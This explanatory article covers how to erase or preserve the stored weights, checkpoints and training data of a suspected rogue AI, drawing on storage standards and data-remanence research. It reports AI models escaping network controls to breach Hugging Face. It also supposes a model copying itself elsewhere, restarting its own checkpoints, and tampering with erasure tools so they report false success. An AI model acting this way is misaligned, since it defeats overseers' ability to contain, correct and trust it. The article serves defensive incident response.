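# Erasing the stored weights and training data of a suspected rogue AI: what sanitisation can guarantee, and when to preserve instead

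## What is stored, and what it means to erase it

A trained artificial intelligence (AI) model is a set of computer files. The most important files hold the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training. Anyone with the weights, the code to run them and enough hardware can start the model. If every copy of the weights is lost, the model has to be trained again before anyone can run it. A developer who suspects that a model is pursuing goals or taking actions that nobody authorised could therefore respond by destroying the files.

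Such a model is called a "suspected" rogue AI because responders often have to act before anyone has confirmed what it was doing. Developers have already faced the choice. OpenAI reported that in July 2026, two of its models under internal testing got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. How much a developer achieves by destroying files in such a case depends on where the files are and how many copies exist.

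### The files and their sizes

Engineers usually store each weight, or parameter, as a 16-bit (2-byte) number. A model with a trillion parameters therefore needs 2 trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes (TB), which fits on a single ordinary hard disk.

Training a model of this size keeps thousands of processors busy for weeks or months, and some of them fail along the way. Developers therefore save the state of the run at intervals. Each save is a checkpoint: a copy of the weights at one moment, sometimes with the extra data that training needs in order to resume. The extra data are much bigger than the weights. They come from the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts every parameter a little after each batch of training data. The usual optimiser, Adam, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the recent gradients (the signals that tell it which way to adjust) and one of their squares.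 Training also relies on a 32-bit master copy of the weights, since many adjustments are so small that they would vanish in rounding to 16 bits. *TierCheck* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures during training, puts the weights at 2 bytes per parameter and everything else at 12, which makes 14:

| Part of a full checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | At a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 2 TB |
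| 32-bit master weights | 4 | 4 TB |
| Adam's average of gradients | 4 | 4 TB |
| Adam's average of squared gradients | 4 | 4 TB |
| Total | 14 | 14 TB |

*LLMTailor* (2026) also finds that a full checkpoint is at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model. It explains that developers accept this size because, without the optimiser's values, training resumes with spikes and noisy updates. For Llama 3.1-8B, a much smaller model with 8 billion parameters, the same arithmetic gives 16 gigabytes (GB) for the weights and 112 GB for a full checkpoint.

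The figure of 14 TB is typical, but it can be lower. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes an optimiser that saves processor memory by keeping each average in 2 bytes, or even 1, without harming the training run. If the checkpoint also stores the averages in this compact form, the total falls to 10 TB or 8 TB. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) explains that the training software divides a checkpoint among the processors and writes many different objects to many files.

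A full checkpoint holds the model twice, as 16-bit working weights and as 32-bit master weights. Of the items in the table, only the two averages are useless for running the model. If a responder deletes the 2 TB of working weights but overlooks the master weights, the working weights can be recovered by rounding the master weights to 16 bits.

The training data may take up more space than the weights. A text collection of ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), at about 4 bytes each, would take up about 40 TB. Anyone with the data, the training code and enough computing power can train a similar model, although the data alone cannot be run. Logs, which record what programs ran and what they connected to, and transcripts of what the model wrote are much smaller than the weights. Erasing them does nothing to stop the model and destroys much of the evidence investigators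 have.

Finally, running a model creates copies of its weights that are easy to overlook. A server loads the weights from storage into working memory, mostly on its graphics processors. If each processor has 80 GB, a 2 TB model needs at least 25 of them, and a busy service runs many such groups, each with a full copy of the weights. The server may also keep a copy on a local drive to restart quickly.

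### What the files sit on

Hard disks store data on spinning platters with a magnetic coating. A head writes each bit as a direction of magnetisation. Hard disks are cheap for their capacity, so they suit datasets and old checkpoints.

Solid-state (flash) drives have no moving parts and store bits as electric charge in memory cells. They are faster than hard disks, so weights that a server must load are often stored on them. The cells wear out with use, and a controller inside the drive spreads the wear by moving data around. As a result, the address the computer uses doesn't show where the data are physically stored.

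Tape is a long magnetic film on a reel. It is slow to search but inexpensive to keep on a shelf for years, and organisations use it for backups. A responder cannot erase a tape on a shelf by typing a command.

Working memory loses its contents when the power goes off. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in the July draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advise most organisations to concentrate on storage that keeps its contents without power. That is sensible for a discarded laptop, but in an AI incident the copy in working memory is the one that is running, so it should be dealt with first.

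Cloud storage is a service that runs on physical drives. The customer sees a volume or a folder, while the provider decides which drives hold it and shares those drives among customers. A developer that rents its storage usually cannot physically access the drives that hold its weights, so it cannot shred them.

### Where erasure falls in an incident

Security teams already have a routine for handling intrusions. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's current guidance on it. The 2012 edition described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. The 2025 edition replaces the cycle with six broader functions, on the grounds that incidents are now frequent and often take weeks or months to clear up. Containment, eradication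 and recovery now fall mostly under the Respond and Recover functions, but the terms have kept their meaning.

Containment means stopping an incident from spreading. Nelson and colleagues' examples are quarantining malware, moving a compromised machine to an isolated network, and halting an infected program. For a rogue model, containment would mean stopping every process that runs it, cutting its network connections, revoking the passwords and access keys it has used, and locking the weights so that nobody can load them.

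Eradication means removing what the incident left behind, by deleting malware, disabling breached accounts and closing the vulnerabilities that let the intruder in. Erasing a rogue model's weights belongs to this stage. Recovery then returns systems to normal operation by restoring them from clean backups or rebuilding them. Nelson and colleagues add that the organisation may have to replace hardware if the intruder is very sophisticated.

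Erasing a model is part of eradication, so it is a separate step that comes after stopping the model. Stopping is quicker, and a responder can undo it. Once the model is contained, there is seldom a technical reason to erase it within the hour, and there are reasons to wait. Nelson and colleagues tell responders to collect incident data and preserve its integrity, and to balance a fast recovery against a thorough investigation.

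But containment may not hold. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, study emergencies in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. They warn that containment may fail if the system has gained significant control over resources before anyone notices, and they found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should set off an emergency response. Doubt about containment is the best argument for erasing quickly, because erasure removes the danger if the model is still weakly confined to the developer's machines. But if the model has already copied itself elsewhere, erasing the developer's files leaves the escaped copy running and deprives investigators of the original.

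The comparison with malware does not hold for recovery. Nelson and colleagues give keeping and testing backups their highest priority, because organisations use them to restore their systems after an attack. But a developer's backups may well contain the weights, so a restore can bring the model back too, perhaps because nobody remembered to switch off automatic restores.

### Sanitisation, and the effort it must withstand

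The technical term for thorough erasure is sanitisation. NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), the second revision of SP 800-88, defines it as a process that makes access to the target data infeasible "for a given level of effort". NIST's glossary also lists a definition from another publication, under which "data recovery is not possible" at all. The newer wording is a weaker guarantee, but it is easier to test because the organisation has to decide whom it wants to keep out.

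Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft describes a range of opponents who might try to recover data, from a person at a keyboard with no special tools or knowledge to one with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques, such as a nation state. The three methods of sanitisation (clear, purge and destroy) offer levels of protection within this range. Ordinary deletion offers less protection than any of them.

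When a user deletes a file, the operating system typically removes the entry that records where the file is and marks the space as free. The data stay in place until other data overwrite them, and until then common recovery software can often find them.

Clear replaces the data in every location the user can address, generally by overwriting it using the device's normal commands. It protects against simple recovery through the same interface. For some equipment, such as a basic phone or an office machine, a factory reset is the only option. The draft counts this as clear even if the reset only deletes the pointers to the data, much as ordinary deletion does, provided the user's interface doesn't help recover the data.

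Purge makes recovery infeasible even for a state-of-the-art laboratory, while leaving the device potentially reusable. It uses dedicated commands that bypass the normal interface, destruction of an encryption key, or physical means such as a strong magnetic field. Destroy makes recovery just as infeasible and also leaves the medium unable to store data again.

| Method | Whom it should keep out | The device afterwards |
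|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | Someone who only browses the files | Usable |
| Clear | Someone with simple recovery tools and the normal interface | Usable |
| Purge | A state-of-the-art laboratory | Potentially reusable |
| Destroy | A state-of-the-art laboratory | Unable to store data |

By definition, purge and destroy set the same standard for preventing recovery, and they differ in what happens to the hardware. Still, the common ranking of the methods in rising order of strength is a fair rule of thumb. People can inspect the remains of destroyed hardware, whereas after a purge they mostly have to trust a status message and the manufacturer who programmed it. Destruction is not available for cloud storage, and Chandramouli and Hibbard write that destroying the key to encrypted data may be the only viable way to purge it there.

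### What the 2025 revision changed

The final text of NIST's revised sanitisation guidelines, published in September 2025, replaced the December 2014 edition (Chandramouli and Hibbard). NIST says the focus has moved from hands-on decisions to running a sanitisation programme across an organisation. The older edition told readers how to sanitise particular kinds of device, but the new one mostly omits these details and refers readers to IEEE 2883, the specifications of the US National Security Agency (NSA), or a standard that the organisation has approved. The exception is the destruction of encryption keys, which the new edition covers in more detail than before.

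Readers who want the command that purges a particular flash drive will therefore need to look elsewhere, usually to the standard from IEEE, an engineering association (IEEE, 2022). It covers both logical and physical storage and sets requirements for each technology. SNIA, a storage industry association, describes it as using the same definition of sanitisation and the same three methods as the guideline, with "Destruct" in place of "Destroy". SNIA also notes the practical benefit that manufacturers and users can claim conformance to the standard's requirements. IEEE's working group has a companion project on virtualised and cloud storage, which is closer to how many developers keep their weights.

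Two smaller changes in the July draft affect how much proof a responder can expect. Chandramouli and Hibbard removed almost all of the earlier language on verification, and they consider it unnecessary to read back samples from a cleared or purged device unless the organisation demands it. Checking for errors and the tool's completion status is normally enough. They also acknowledge that dedicated erase commands require trust in the vendor. Skipping the sampling is reasonable for a company that retires thousands of office drives a year, but a developer that must convince a regulator, or itself, that a dangerous model is gone would probably want the samples read.

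### A standard for keeping secrets

All of this guidance is meant to keep data confidential. The final text, as quoted in Beard (2025), addresses media "before disposal, reuse, or leaving the effective control of an organization". The opponent is a stranger who buys a used drive, intercepts one on its way to repair or finds one in the rubbish, and wants to read what is on it. An organisation following the guideline chooses its method according to how much harm disclosure would do.

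A responder to a rogue AI has a different aim, to ensure that the model never runs again. Protecting confidentiality also serves that aim when the danger is a thief with a discarded drive, but not in every case. In their draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard allow an organisation to throw away a mass-produced software disc in its unopened package without sanitising it, because nothing on it is secret. By the same reasoning, a model whose weights anyone can freely download would need no sanitisation, even though every copy can run.

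Another difference is that confidentiality standards allow people inside the organisation to see the data, so a drive that stays under the organisation's control may need little or no treatment. In a rogue AI incident, these drives are the main concern. An engineer might load an old checkpoint for an experiment without knowing its history, or a scheduled job might start it. The model itself might also start it if it still has access to the developer's systems.

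If one page of a medical record survives on a drive, confidentiality is breached, but a small surviving piece of a weights file is not a working model, even if it reveals something about one. So a method that falls short for secrecy might be good enough to stop a model from running. A worse error is to purge one drive to the highest standard and assume the job is done while an intact copy remains on another.

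The draft guidance gives little help with that error. It assumes that an organisation can correctly identify where its information is, and explicitly leaves finding out beyond its scope, though this is most of the responder's work. The certificate it recommends for each sanitised device includes the serial number, the method, the tool and the person who checked the result, but recording the location of backups is optional.

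### Three aims that the word "erase" covers

A developer that announces it has erased a model might mean that it has erased a device, erased every copy of a file, or removed a capability from the world. Each of these claims needs more evidence than the one before it.

The standards are designed for erasing devices. A device has a serial number, most types have an accepted erasure method, and someone can sign for the result. With care and the right equipment, an organisation can erase a device to a high level of assurance.

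To erase every copy of a file, one must first find them all. Suppose a developer keeps twenty full checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model at each of two sites. At 14 TB each, they take up 560 TB, not counting the servers, the backup tapes and the copies that researchers made for their own experiments. The checkpoints alone would fill 28 drives of 20 TB, and storage systems usually spread files over many more. The erasure fails if even one intact 2 TB copy of the weights remains.

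A shared drive may also hold pieces of the model next to another team's or customer's data. Chandramouli and Hibbard prefer to sanitise the whole device, because data can spill into areas that ordinary commands do not reach, but they accept partial sanitisation where the alternative is to do nothing. They also caution that if an organisation loses track of its media during the process, its certificates will show only that it sanitised particular items, not that it sanitised everything. The certificates therefore cannot rule out a copy that nobody recorded.

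Removing a capability from the world is harder still, and sanitisation cannot do it. The developer still has the training data, the code and the staff who know how the model was built. It may also have trained other models from the erased one or on its outputs. Other developers are building similar systems. In July 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported a widespread view that openly downloadable models trail the closed models behind the Hugging Face attack by three to six months. It also noted that users can sometimes remove the open models' safeguards.

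Chandramouli and Hibbard advise organisations to consider how long their data will remain sensitive before they choose a sanitisation method. If the estimate above is about right, a dangerous skill in a single unreleased model may stay exclusive for only a few months, so a developer that erases the weights to keep the skill out of circulation gains roughly that much time. Erasing the weights because the model disobeyed its operators may have a more lasting effect, since other developers may reach the same level of skill without reproducing whatever caused the disobedience. This holds only if the developer finds every copy and no derivative has inherited the fault.

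## Overwriting and built-in erase commands

A responder can use software to erase a drive that holds the weights, either by overwriting the data or by sending the drive its built-in erase command. Both methods work well on some drives and badly on others. Both also depend on the computer and the drive carrying out instructions correctly, which is not a safe assumption if the suspected model had access to the machine.

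### Deleted files

The contents of a deleted file are easy to get back. *Investigation of Data Deletion Vulnerabilities in NAND Flash Memory Based Storage* (2020) reports recovering 100% of the data after ordinary delete and erase commands in Windows and Linux.

A popular way to erase what deleted files leave behind is to fill the free space with one huge file, which should overwrite it. Garfinkel and Malan tested this in 2006. The method overwrote file data on three file systems used by Windows and Apple computers, but not on three used by Linux. In one case the huge file missed 60 MB of a 488 MB device. AI servers mostly run Linux, and although their file systems are usually newer than the ones tested, the result is still a good reason not to rely on this method.

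### Overwriting a hard disk

On a hard disk, an address normally corresponds to a fixed place on a platter, so writing to the address replaces the data there. Specialists have argued for years about whether a trace of the old data survives.

The worry that overwritten data can be recovered comes largely from Gutmann (1996), in *Secure Deletion of Data from Magnetic and Solid-State Memory*. A disk head sets the magnetisation imperfectly, so writing a one over a zero gives about 0.95, while writing a one over a one gives about 1.05. The disk reads both as one, but more sensitive equipment could tell them apart. The head also never returns to exactly the same position, so strips of old data can survive along the edges of a track. Gutmann argued that a magnetic force microscope, which maps magnetisation by moving a tiny magnetic tip across the surface, could reveal them.

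Gutmann proposed a sequence of 35 overwrites. Eight use random data, and the other 27 use patterns aimed at the encoding methods of the time. For the newest disks of 1996, whose signal processing was too complex to target with specific patterns, Gutmann recommended only random data and expected overwritten data to be harder to recover. Many people adopted the full 35 passes, although no single disk needs all of them.

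Wright, Kleiman and Sundhar tested whether overwritten data can be recovered in *Overwriting Hard Drive Data* (2008). They wrote known data to disks, overwrote it, and tried to recover the earlier bits with a magnetic force microscope. They identified a single bit correctly 92% of the time on an older disk that had held no other data, but 56% of the time on an older disk that had seen ordinary use, where guessing would give 50%.

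These errors compound quickly. If bit errors are independent, the chance of recovering a whole 16-bit weight is about 26% in the favourable case (0.92¹⁶) and less than one in 10,000 on the used disk. A model can tolerate small errors in its weights, but in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, eight of the bits set the number's scale, and one wrong bit among them can make a weight many times too large or too small. Even at 92%, about half the weights would have at least one such error, so the model would very probably not work.

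In *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011), Wei, Grupp and colleagues knew of no public demonstration of bulk recovery from an overwritten hard disk, though they allowed that someone might have done it in secret. In their July 2025 draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard tell organisations to avoid multiple passes because the extra passes add very little protection. One complete pass over a working hard disk is enough to stop a model from running again.

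That pass can miss data in two places. When a sector fails, the disk moves its data to a spare, and ordinary writes can no longer reach the old sector. A 512-byte sector holds only 256 weights at 16 bits each, far too few to matter. Hybrid disks are a more serious problem because they also contain flash memory. The NSA's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026) warns that any enterprise hard disk made after 2012 may be a hybrid. For hard disks, the manual lists only physical methods, such as degaussing and incineration, and refers readers to its product lists for other methods. But the NSA aims to protect secrets, which requires stricter erasure than stopping a model does.

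Overwriting is also slow. A 20 TB disk that writes 250 MB a second needs 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours, for one pass. Reading it all back takes as long again, and 35 passes would take over a month. Overwriting 28 such disks, enough for the forty checkpoints in the earlier example, would take 22 hours if done all at once, but nearly four weeks one after another. When time is short, it makes sense to start with the weights. Overwriting a 2 TB copy takes a little over two hours, but it erases the weights only if the file system writes new data in the same place as the old, and some file systems do not.

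### Why flash is different

Flash memory cannot replace data in place. A chip stores data in pages, typically of 16 KB in current designs, and groups hundreds of pages into a block. The controller can write to an empty page, but it can only erase whole blocks. When the computer overwrites an address, the controller therefore writes the new data to an empty page elsewhere, updates its internal map to point the address there, and marks the old page as invalid (Buddhanoy, Milenkovic and colleagues, 2025, *Page-Overwrite Data Sanitization in 3D NAND Flash*).

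After an overwrite, reading the address returns the new data, but the old page keeps its contents until the controller needs the space and erases the block. Controllers delay erasing because it is slow, wears out the cells and requires first moving any valid data out of the block.

Flash drives also contain more memory than their advertised capacity, and the controller uses the extra as working space. The drives that Wei and colleagues examined had 6% to 25% extra. After writing 1,000 small files to one drive and taking it apart, the team found up to 16 old copies of some files. At 25%, an 8 TB drive would have 2 TB in reserve, enough to hold the 16-bit weights of a trillion-parameter model.

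Nobody can load a model from invalid pages through the drive's normal interface. The data left in them are still a danger if someone might take the drive apart, or if altered firmware (the software inside the drive) can reach them. Reading the chips from a dismantled drive is inexpensive. Wei and colleagues built their chip reader for $1,000 and thought a simpler one would cost as little as $200.

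### What survived on the chips

Most tests of erasure read the drive's contents through its normal interface. Wei and colleagues instead filled each drive with a recognisable pattern, erased it, removed the flash chips and read them directly.

They tested the built-in erase command first. Eight of the 12 drives reported supporting it. One of these encrypted its data, so the team could not tell whether the erasure had worked. Only four of the other seven erased reliably. Two had a bug that made the command erase just the first address unless the firmware had recently restarted, but both drives reported the failure. The last drive reported success even though all of its data was intact and a computer could still open its file system.

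Overwriting the entire drive worked better than the design of flash might suggest, because writing enough new data forces the controller to reuse most of its old blocks. Two passes were usually enough on the eight drives that did not encrypt, but one drive still held about 1 GB (1%) of the old data after 20 passes.

Overwriting a single file was the worst option. All 13 published methods the team tried failed. The team reported that 4% to 75% of the file survived on solid-state drives, although some individual runs left much less. For a 2 TB weights file, that range is 80 GB to 1.5 TB. Overwriting the free space 100 times after deleting files still left 79% to 87% of the deleted data on the drive. A hurried responder is likely to try overwriting a single file when the server has to stay in use.

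These results are old and come from a small sample, so the failure rate of three in seven is weak evidence about the drives in a data centre in 2026. The kinds of failure are still worth guarding against. In a mailing-list post, *Data remanence on solid state storage*, Gilmore (2024), a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, reported looking for later studies and finding none as rigorous, and called for someone to repeat the work on current drives.

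Wei and colleagues proposed erasing a single page, without erasing its whole block, by overwriting it in place with zeros. Buddhanoy and colleagues later tested this on modern chips from three makers. It removed practically all of the target data, but on chips that store three bits per cell it also corrupted neighbouring pages. Median error rates there were about 5% or 13%, depending on the type of cell, both well beyond what a drive's error correction can repair. Their gentler version kept errors below 0.8% on fresh blocks and removed more than 90% of the unwanted data, but it is a proposal for future controllers, and responders cannot run it today.

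*In Search of Lost Data* (2025) describes tests on 614 cheap USB drives sold as original. Researchers recovered user data from 75 of them, because the drives contained reused chips that nobody had properly erased. This is evidence of careless suppliers more than of faulty erase commands, but it shows how long data can survive on flash.

### Built-in erase commands

Drives accept instructions in one of three command languages. ATA is common in personal computers, SCSI in servers and tape systems, and NVMe in fast flash drives. All three now include a command to sanitize the whole drive. *Storage Sanitization*, by the chair of IEEE's storage security group (Suhler, 2024), lists three forms of this command: overwrite, block erase and cryptographic erase. These forms differ from the older ATA command that Wei and colleagues tested, and from TRIM, which an operating system sends to a flash drive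 when a user deletes files.

| Instruction | What the drive should do | Does it cover spare flash? |
|---|---|---|
| TRIM | Treat certain addresses as unused and erase them when convenient | Not reliably |
| ATA Security Erase | Fill all user-accessible areas with zeros or ones | Not necessarily |
| Sanitize: overwrite | Write a pattern wherever there are or could be data | Yes, but mainly for hard disks |
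| Sanitize: block erase | Erase every block that holds user data | Yes |
| Sanitize: cryptographic erase | Destroy the key to encrypted data | Yes, if the drive encrypted everything |

Among the commands that do not depend on encryption, block erase is usually the best for flash. SNIA estimates that it takes seconds to minutes for an entire drive, compared with hours for an overwrite. According to Suhler, a drive accepts no reads or writes until the operation succeeds, and if it fails, the organisation may have to destroy the drive. The command normally covers the whole drive, and in 2024 standards groups were still working on ways to sanitise only one user's share.

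Wei and colleagues note that TRIM has no reliable effect on security. After TRIM, many drives return zeros for an address even though the old data are still in the cells, so a quick check can wrongly suggest that the data have been erased.

For every row of the table, the maker's firmware both carries out the command and reports the result. The argument for using these commands is that the maker knows the drive better than anyone, but firmware has bugs. Gutmann found in 1996 that some disks responded to a format command by doing nothing, and that one popular model ignored all writes when a particular option was on. Wei and colleagues concluded that users should test each implementation before they trust it. Suhler's group was exploring a certification programme in 2024.

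A block erase is also hard to verify. Drives store error-correcting codes with the data, and after an erase these codes no longer match, so trying to read the block returns an error instead of its contents. NVMe has added a verification state in which a drive that has just completed a sanitize command returns what it reads despite the errors. This is an improvement, but the check still relies on the drive's firmware to report the contents accurately. *Security of IoT Device* (2022) describes reading every physical block as the most reliable check, but impractical because of the enormous time and cost.

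### When the model may have tampered with the machine

A model with administrator access to a server could do more damage than a faulty drive, because it could alter the software that responders use for erasure. The altered software might discard the erase command and report success. It might also return zeros to any program that checks the drive. Running a second checking tool on the same server would not help, because its requests pass through the same operating system.

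Responders can avoid running the installed operating system by starting the server from trusted media, such as a read-only USB stick prepared on a machine the model never reached. The server's start-up firmware still runs before anything on the stick. Moving the drive to a clean computer avoids that firmware too, so the only firmware from the original server that still runs is the drive's own.

A drive's firmware can be altered, though this is difficult and responders would be right to suspect it last. In 2015 the security company Kaspersky Lab described espionage tools that could reprogram hard disks from more than a dozen brands and create a hidden storage area that survived reformatting.

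Reading the drive back on the clean computer would catch an ordinary failure, such as the one in Wei and colleagues' test, where a drive reported a successful erase but left its file system intact. Altered firmware that returns zeros for every address without erasing anything would still pass this check.

Random data make a much better test. The responder fills the whole drive with random numbers generated on the clean computer, and only then reads them all back. Random numbers cannot be compressed, so a drive that returns every one correctly must be storing every one. Any old data it still holds has to fit in its spare space. Perito and Tsudik developed this argument for small embedded devices in 2010, calling it "proofs of secure erasure". The clean computer can regenerate the numbers from a short secret seed, so it does not need 20 TB of its own to make the comparison.

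The test proves less when a drive has more spare space. Gutmann described one method of handling bad sectors that reserves 1% to 3% of a disk. At 3%, a 20 TB disk could hide 600 GB, less than a third of the 2 TB model. A flash drive with 25% extra capacity might still hide all of it. The test takes about 44 hours for the 20 TB disk, and it assumes that the drive has no more physical capacity than its maker states.

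Removing the chips and reading them directly is the only one of these checks that bypasses the drive's firmware. It ruins the drive, and if the drive encrypts its data, it shows little about whether the data can be recovered, because encrypted data looks like random noise whether or not the key still exists. A developer could test one drive of each model and firmware version this way to look for bugs left by the manufacturer, but a clean result would not rule out tampering with a different drive. If responders seriously suspect the firmware, destroying the drive will usually be cheaper than proving it is clean.

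### Working memory and graphics processors

Cutting the power clears working memory, but not instantly. *Lest We Remember* (Halderman et al., 2008) measured how fast the contents fade. At normal temperatures, the data disappeared within seconds or tens of seconds. In chips cooled to about −50 °C, fewer than 1% of the bits had changed after ten minutes without power, long enough to move the chips to another machine and extract encryption keys. This attack needs a person at the server to cool the chips. A model cannot do it alone, so leaving the server unplugged for a few minutes should be enough to clear the memory.

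Stopping the program without cutting the power is less certain to clear the memory. In *LeftoverLocals* (2024), Sorensen and Khlaaf showed that on some graphics processors from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination, one program could read what another had left in an area called local memory. They used this to reconstruct a language model's replies to another user. Local memory is much too small to hold a large model's weights, which sit in the processor's main memory. Still, the finding is a reason to power down the whole server rather than assume the processor wipes its memory between jobs.

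Cutting the power does not erase memory contents that have already been written to a drive. Gutmann warned that operating systems move data from memory to a swap file on disk when memory runs short. Crash reports can also contain copies of memory. A responder who has erased every known weights file on a server should therefore also look for swap files and crash reports, or sanitise the whole drive.

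## Destroying the encryption key

A developer that stores its weights only in encrypted form can make them unreadable by destroying the encryption key and leaving the files in place. This method, called cryptographic erase, is the fastest way to sanitise a large amount of storage, and it also works on encrypted copies that nobody can find. However, if even one copy of the key survives, the weights can still be decrypted.

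### How it works

Encryption uses a key, which is a long random number, to scramble data into unreadable ciphertext. Storage systems often use at least two keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a wrapping key encrypts the data key, so the system can safely keep the wrapped data key beside the data. The wrapping key stays somewhere better protected, such as a separate key server, and may itself be wrapped by a third key. To load the model, a server has the key server unwrap the data key, then uses the data key to decrypt the weights.

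A responder erases the model by destroying the data key, which leaves only ciphertext on the drive. Destroying the wrapping key has the same effect, as long as nobody has kept an unwrapped copy of the data key.

A 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes, whether it protects one 2 TB copy of the weights or a building full of drives. Chandramouli and Hibbard therefore expect cryptographic erase to take a fraction of a second, whereas overwriting the 28 disks in the earlier example would take at least 22 hours.

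Someone with the ciphertext but no key could try every possible key, but there are 2²⁵⁶ of them, or about 10⁷⁷. A billion machines, each testing a billion billion keys a second (far faster than any existing computer), would need about 4 × 10⁴² years to try them all. The universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. A quantum computer could in theory cut the search to about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is still out of reach.

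These figures assume that the cipher has no serious flaw. Because the ciphertext survives, a thief could store it and wait for someone to find a flaw. Responders can reduce this risk by overwriting or block-erasing the drives once they have time.

Cryptographic erase has the great advantage that it can erase copies nobody recorded. If a forgotten backup tape holds the same ciphertext, destroying the key makes the data on the tape unreadable too. But a program that copies a file normally reads the decrypted version, and the new copy gets whatever encryption its destination uses, if any. Destroying the original key therefore probably won't erase a checkpoint that a researcher copied for an experiment.

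Separate keys also let a developer erase one model from shared storage. SNIA (2024) describes a feature called Key Per I/O, which lets each write command use a different key. A separate key manager holds the keys, and the drive does not retain them when it loses power. A developer that gave each checkpoint its own key could erase one checkpoint by destroying its key, without affecting other teams' data.

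### The conditions

In their July 2025 draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard tell organisations not to rely on cryptographic erase if the device held sensitive data before encryption was turned on, or if nobody knows whether it did. For example, if engineers copied weights to a flash drive in January and encrypted them in March, the memory pages written in January may still hold readable weights.

The key must also be strong, and even a 256-bit key is weak if it wasn't generated with enough randomness. If a faulty generator could produce only 2⁴⁰ different keys, a machine testing a billion a second would try them all in about 18 minutes. A key derived from a short password has the same weakness. US federal agencies must use encryption modules validated under a government standard, FIPS 140, and this validation gives some assurance of key strength.

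The hardest condition to meet is destroying every copy of the key. Organisations back up their keys, and some place a copy in escrow, leaving it with another party in case they lose their own. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against trusting cryptographic erase in these cases unless the organisation is highly confident about how and where it kept those copies. They have a similar worry about encryption software, which often stores its keys in ordinary files. If there is doubt, they recommend adding a second sanitisation method.

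For the final text, Chandramouli and Hibbard expanded the types of key that organisations may use for cryptographic erase and clarified when keys managed outside the device may be acceptable. According to BitRaser, a seller of erasure software, the final text still warns about backed-up, escrowed or externally stored keys. AI developers will normally have such keys. Losing the only key to a model that took months to train would be very expensive, so a careful developer keeps backups, each of which must also be destroyed.

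For destroying the key itself, the final text refers to zeroisation as defined in ISO/IEC 19790, an international standard for cryptographic equipment. Zeroisation can mean overwriting the key with zeros, ones or random data. Overwriting is unreliable on flash memory, so the draft gives block erase as its example for solid-state drives.

The draft also includes a sample of the statement that manufacturers should publish about their drives. The sample describes an imaginary drive that tries to rewrite the key's location if it finds a defect there, then reports success if the rest of the operation worked. If a real drive does the same, a key could survive in a defective cell after the drive reports success, so responders should ask the manufacturer whether its drives behave this way. Reading the drive back cannot show whether the key survived, so the main evidence is the record of how the developer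 created, copied and destroyed its keys.

### Drives that encrypt themselves

Many drives encrypt everything written to them with a data key that they generate and store internally. The owner can set a password, and nobody should be able to obtain the data key without it. Meijer and van Gastel, in *Self-encrypting deception* (2019), examined the firmware of nine such solid-state drives from three manufacturers and found that on many of them the data key could be obtained without the password.

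| Drive | What the researchers found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Crucial MX100, MX200 | The drive checks the password but does not need it to obtain the data key | Compromised |
| Crucial MX300 | The drive keeps a copy of its master key under an all-zero password | Compromised |
| SanDisk X600 | The drive keeps a similar copy in every set-up but one | Probably compromised |
| Samsung 840 EVO, 850 EVO | One password mode leaves the data key unprotected | Depends on the mode |
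| Samsung 950 PRO | It has the same flaw, in a mode that few owners are likely to use | Probably safe |
| Samsung T3, T5 (portable) | The drive does not need the password to obtain the data key | Compromised |

The researchers connected a debugging device to the MX100's circuit board and altered the password check to accept any password, after which the drive decrypted everything.

Most of these flaws concern the drives' password protection. If a responder destroyed the password to an MX100 to cut off access, the weights would remain fully readable. The drive's erase command works differently, by replacing the data key. Meijer and van Gastel found no fault in how the drives generated keys, so their study does not show that the erase commands failed.

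The researchers also found that when a user set a password on the 840 EVO, the drive wrote a new key record, and about one time in 20 it put the record in a new place. The old record, which held the unprotected data key, then stayed on the chip, and they used it to recover data. About a week of office use would normally overwrite the old record, but not if responders have put the drive in storage. An erase command that only wrote a new key record could leave the old key behind in the same way. Samsung told the researchers that later models keep the record in a fixed place.

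The MX100 also had a manufacturer's diagnostic command that let software on the computer write anywhere in the drive's memory. Meijer and van Gastel warned that malware could use it to infect the firmware. This weakness matters if a model has had administrator access.

These drives went on sale years ago, and most were made for personal computers. TechSpot's *Hardware-based disk encryption can be bypassed in certain SSDs* reported that Crucial had released fixes for all its affected drives. Samsung updated its portable models and recommended software encryption for the EVO drives. Seagate told CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of security flaws, that its self-encrypting drives were not affected. The study is therefore weak evidence about the drives in a modern data centre, but it is still a good reason to encrypt weights in software before they reach the drive and to keep that key elsewhere.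 The data then have two layers of encryption, and destroying either key makes them unreadable.

### Keys held by a cloud provider

Developers that rent storage often keep their wrapping keys in the provider's key management service. These services delay deletion because a customer who deletes the wrong key permanently loses the data. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, requires a wait of 7 to 30 days, with a default of 30. The actual wait can be up to a day longer.

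Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* also gives a default wait of 30 days. For keys created in the service, customers can choose a wait of 1 to 120 days, but they set it when they create the key, so a responder cannot count on shortening it during an incident. After the wait, the customer can no longer recover the key, but Google Cloud's *Key version states* allows another 45 days for it to be removed from all of the company's active and backup systems. With the default setting, complete removal can take 75 days.

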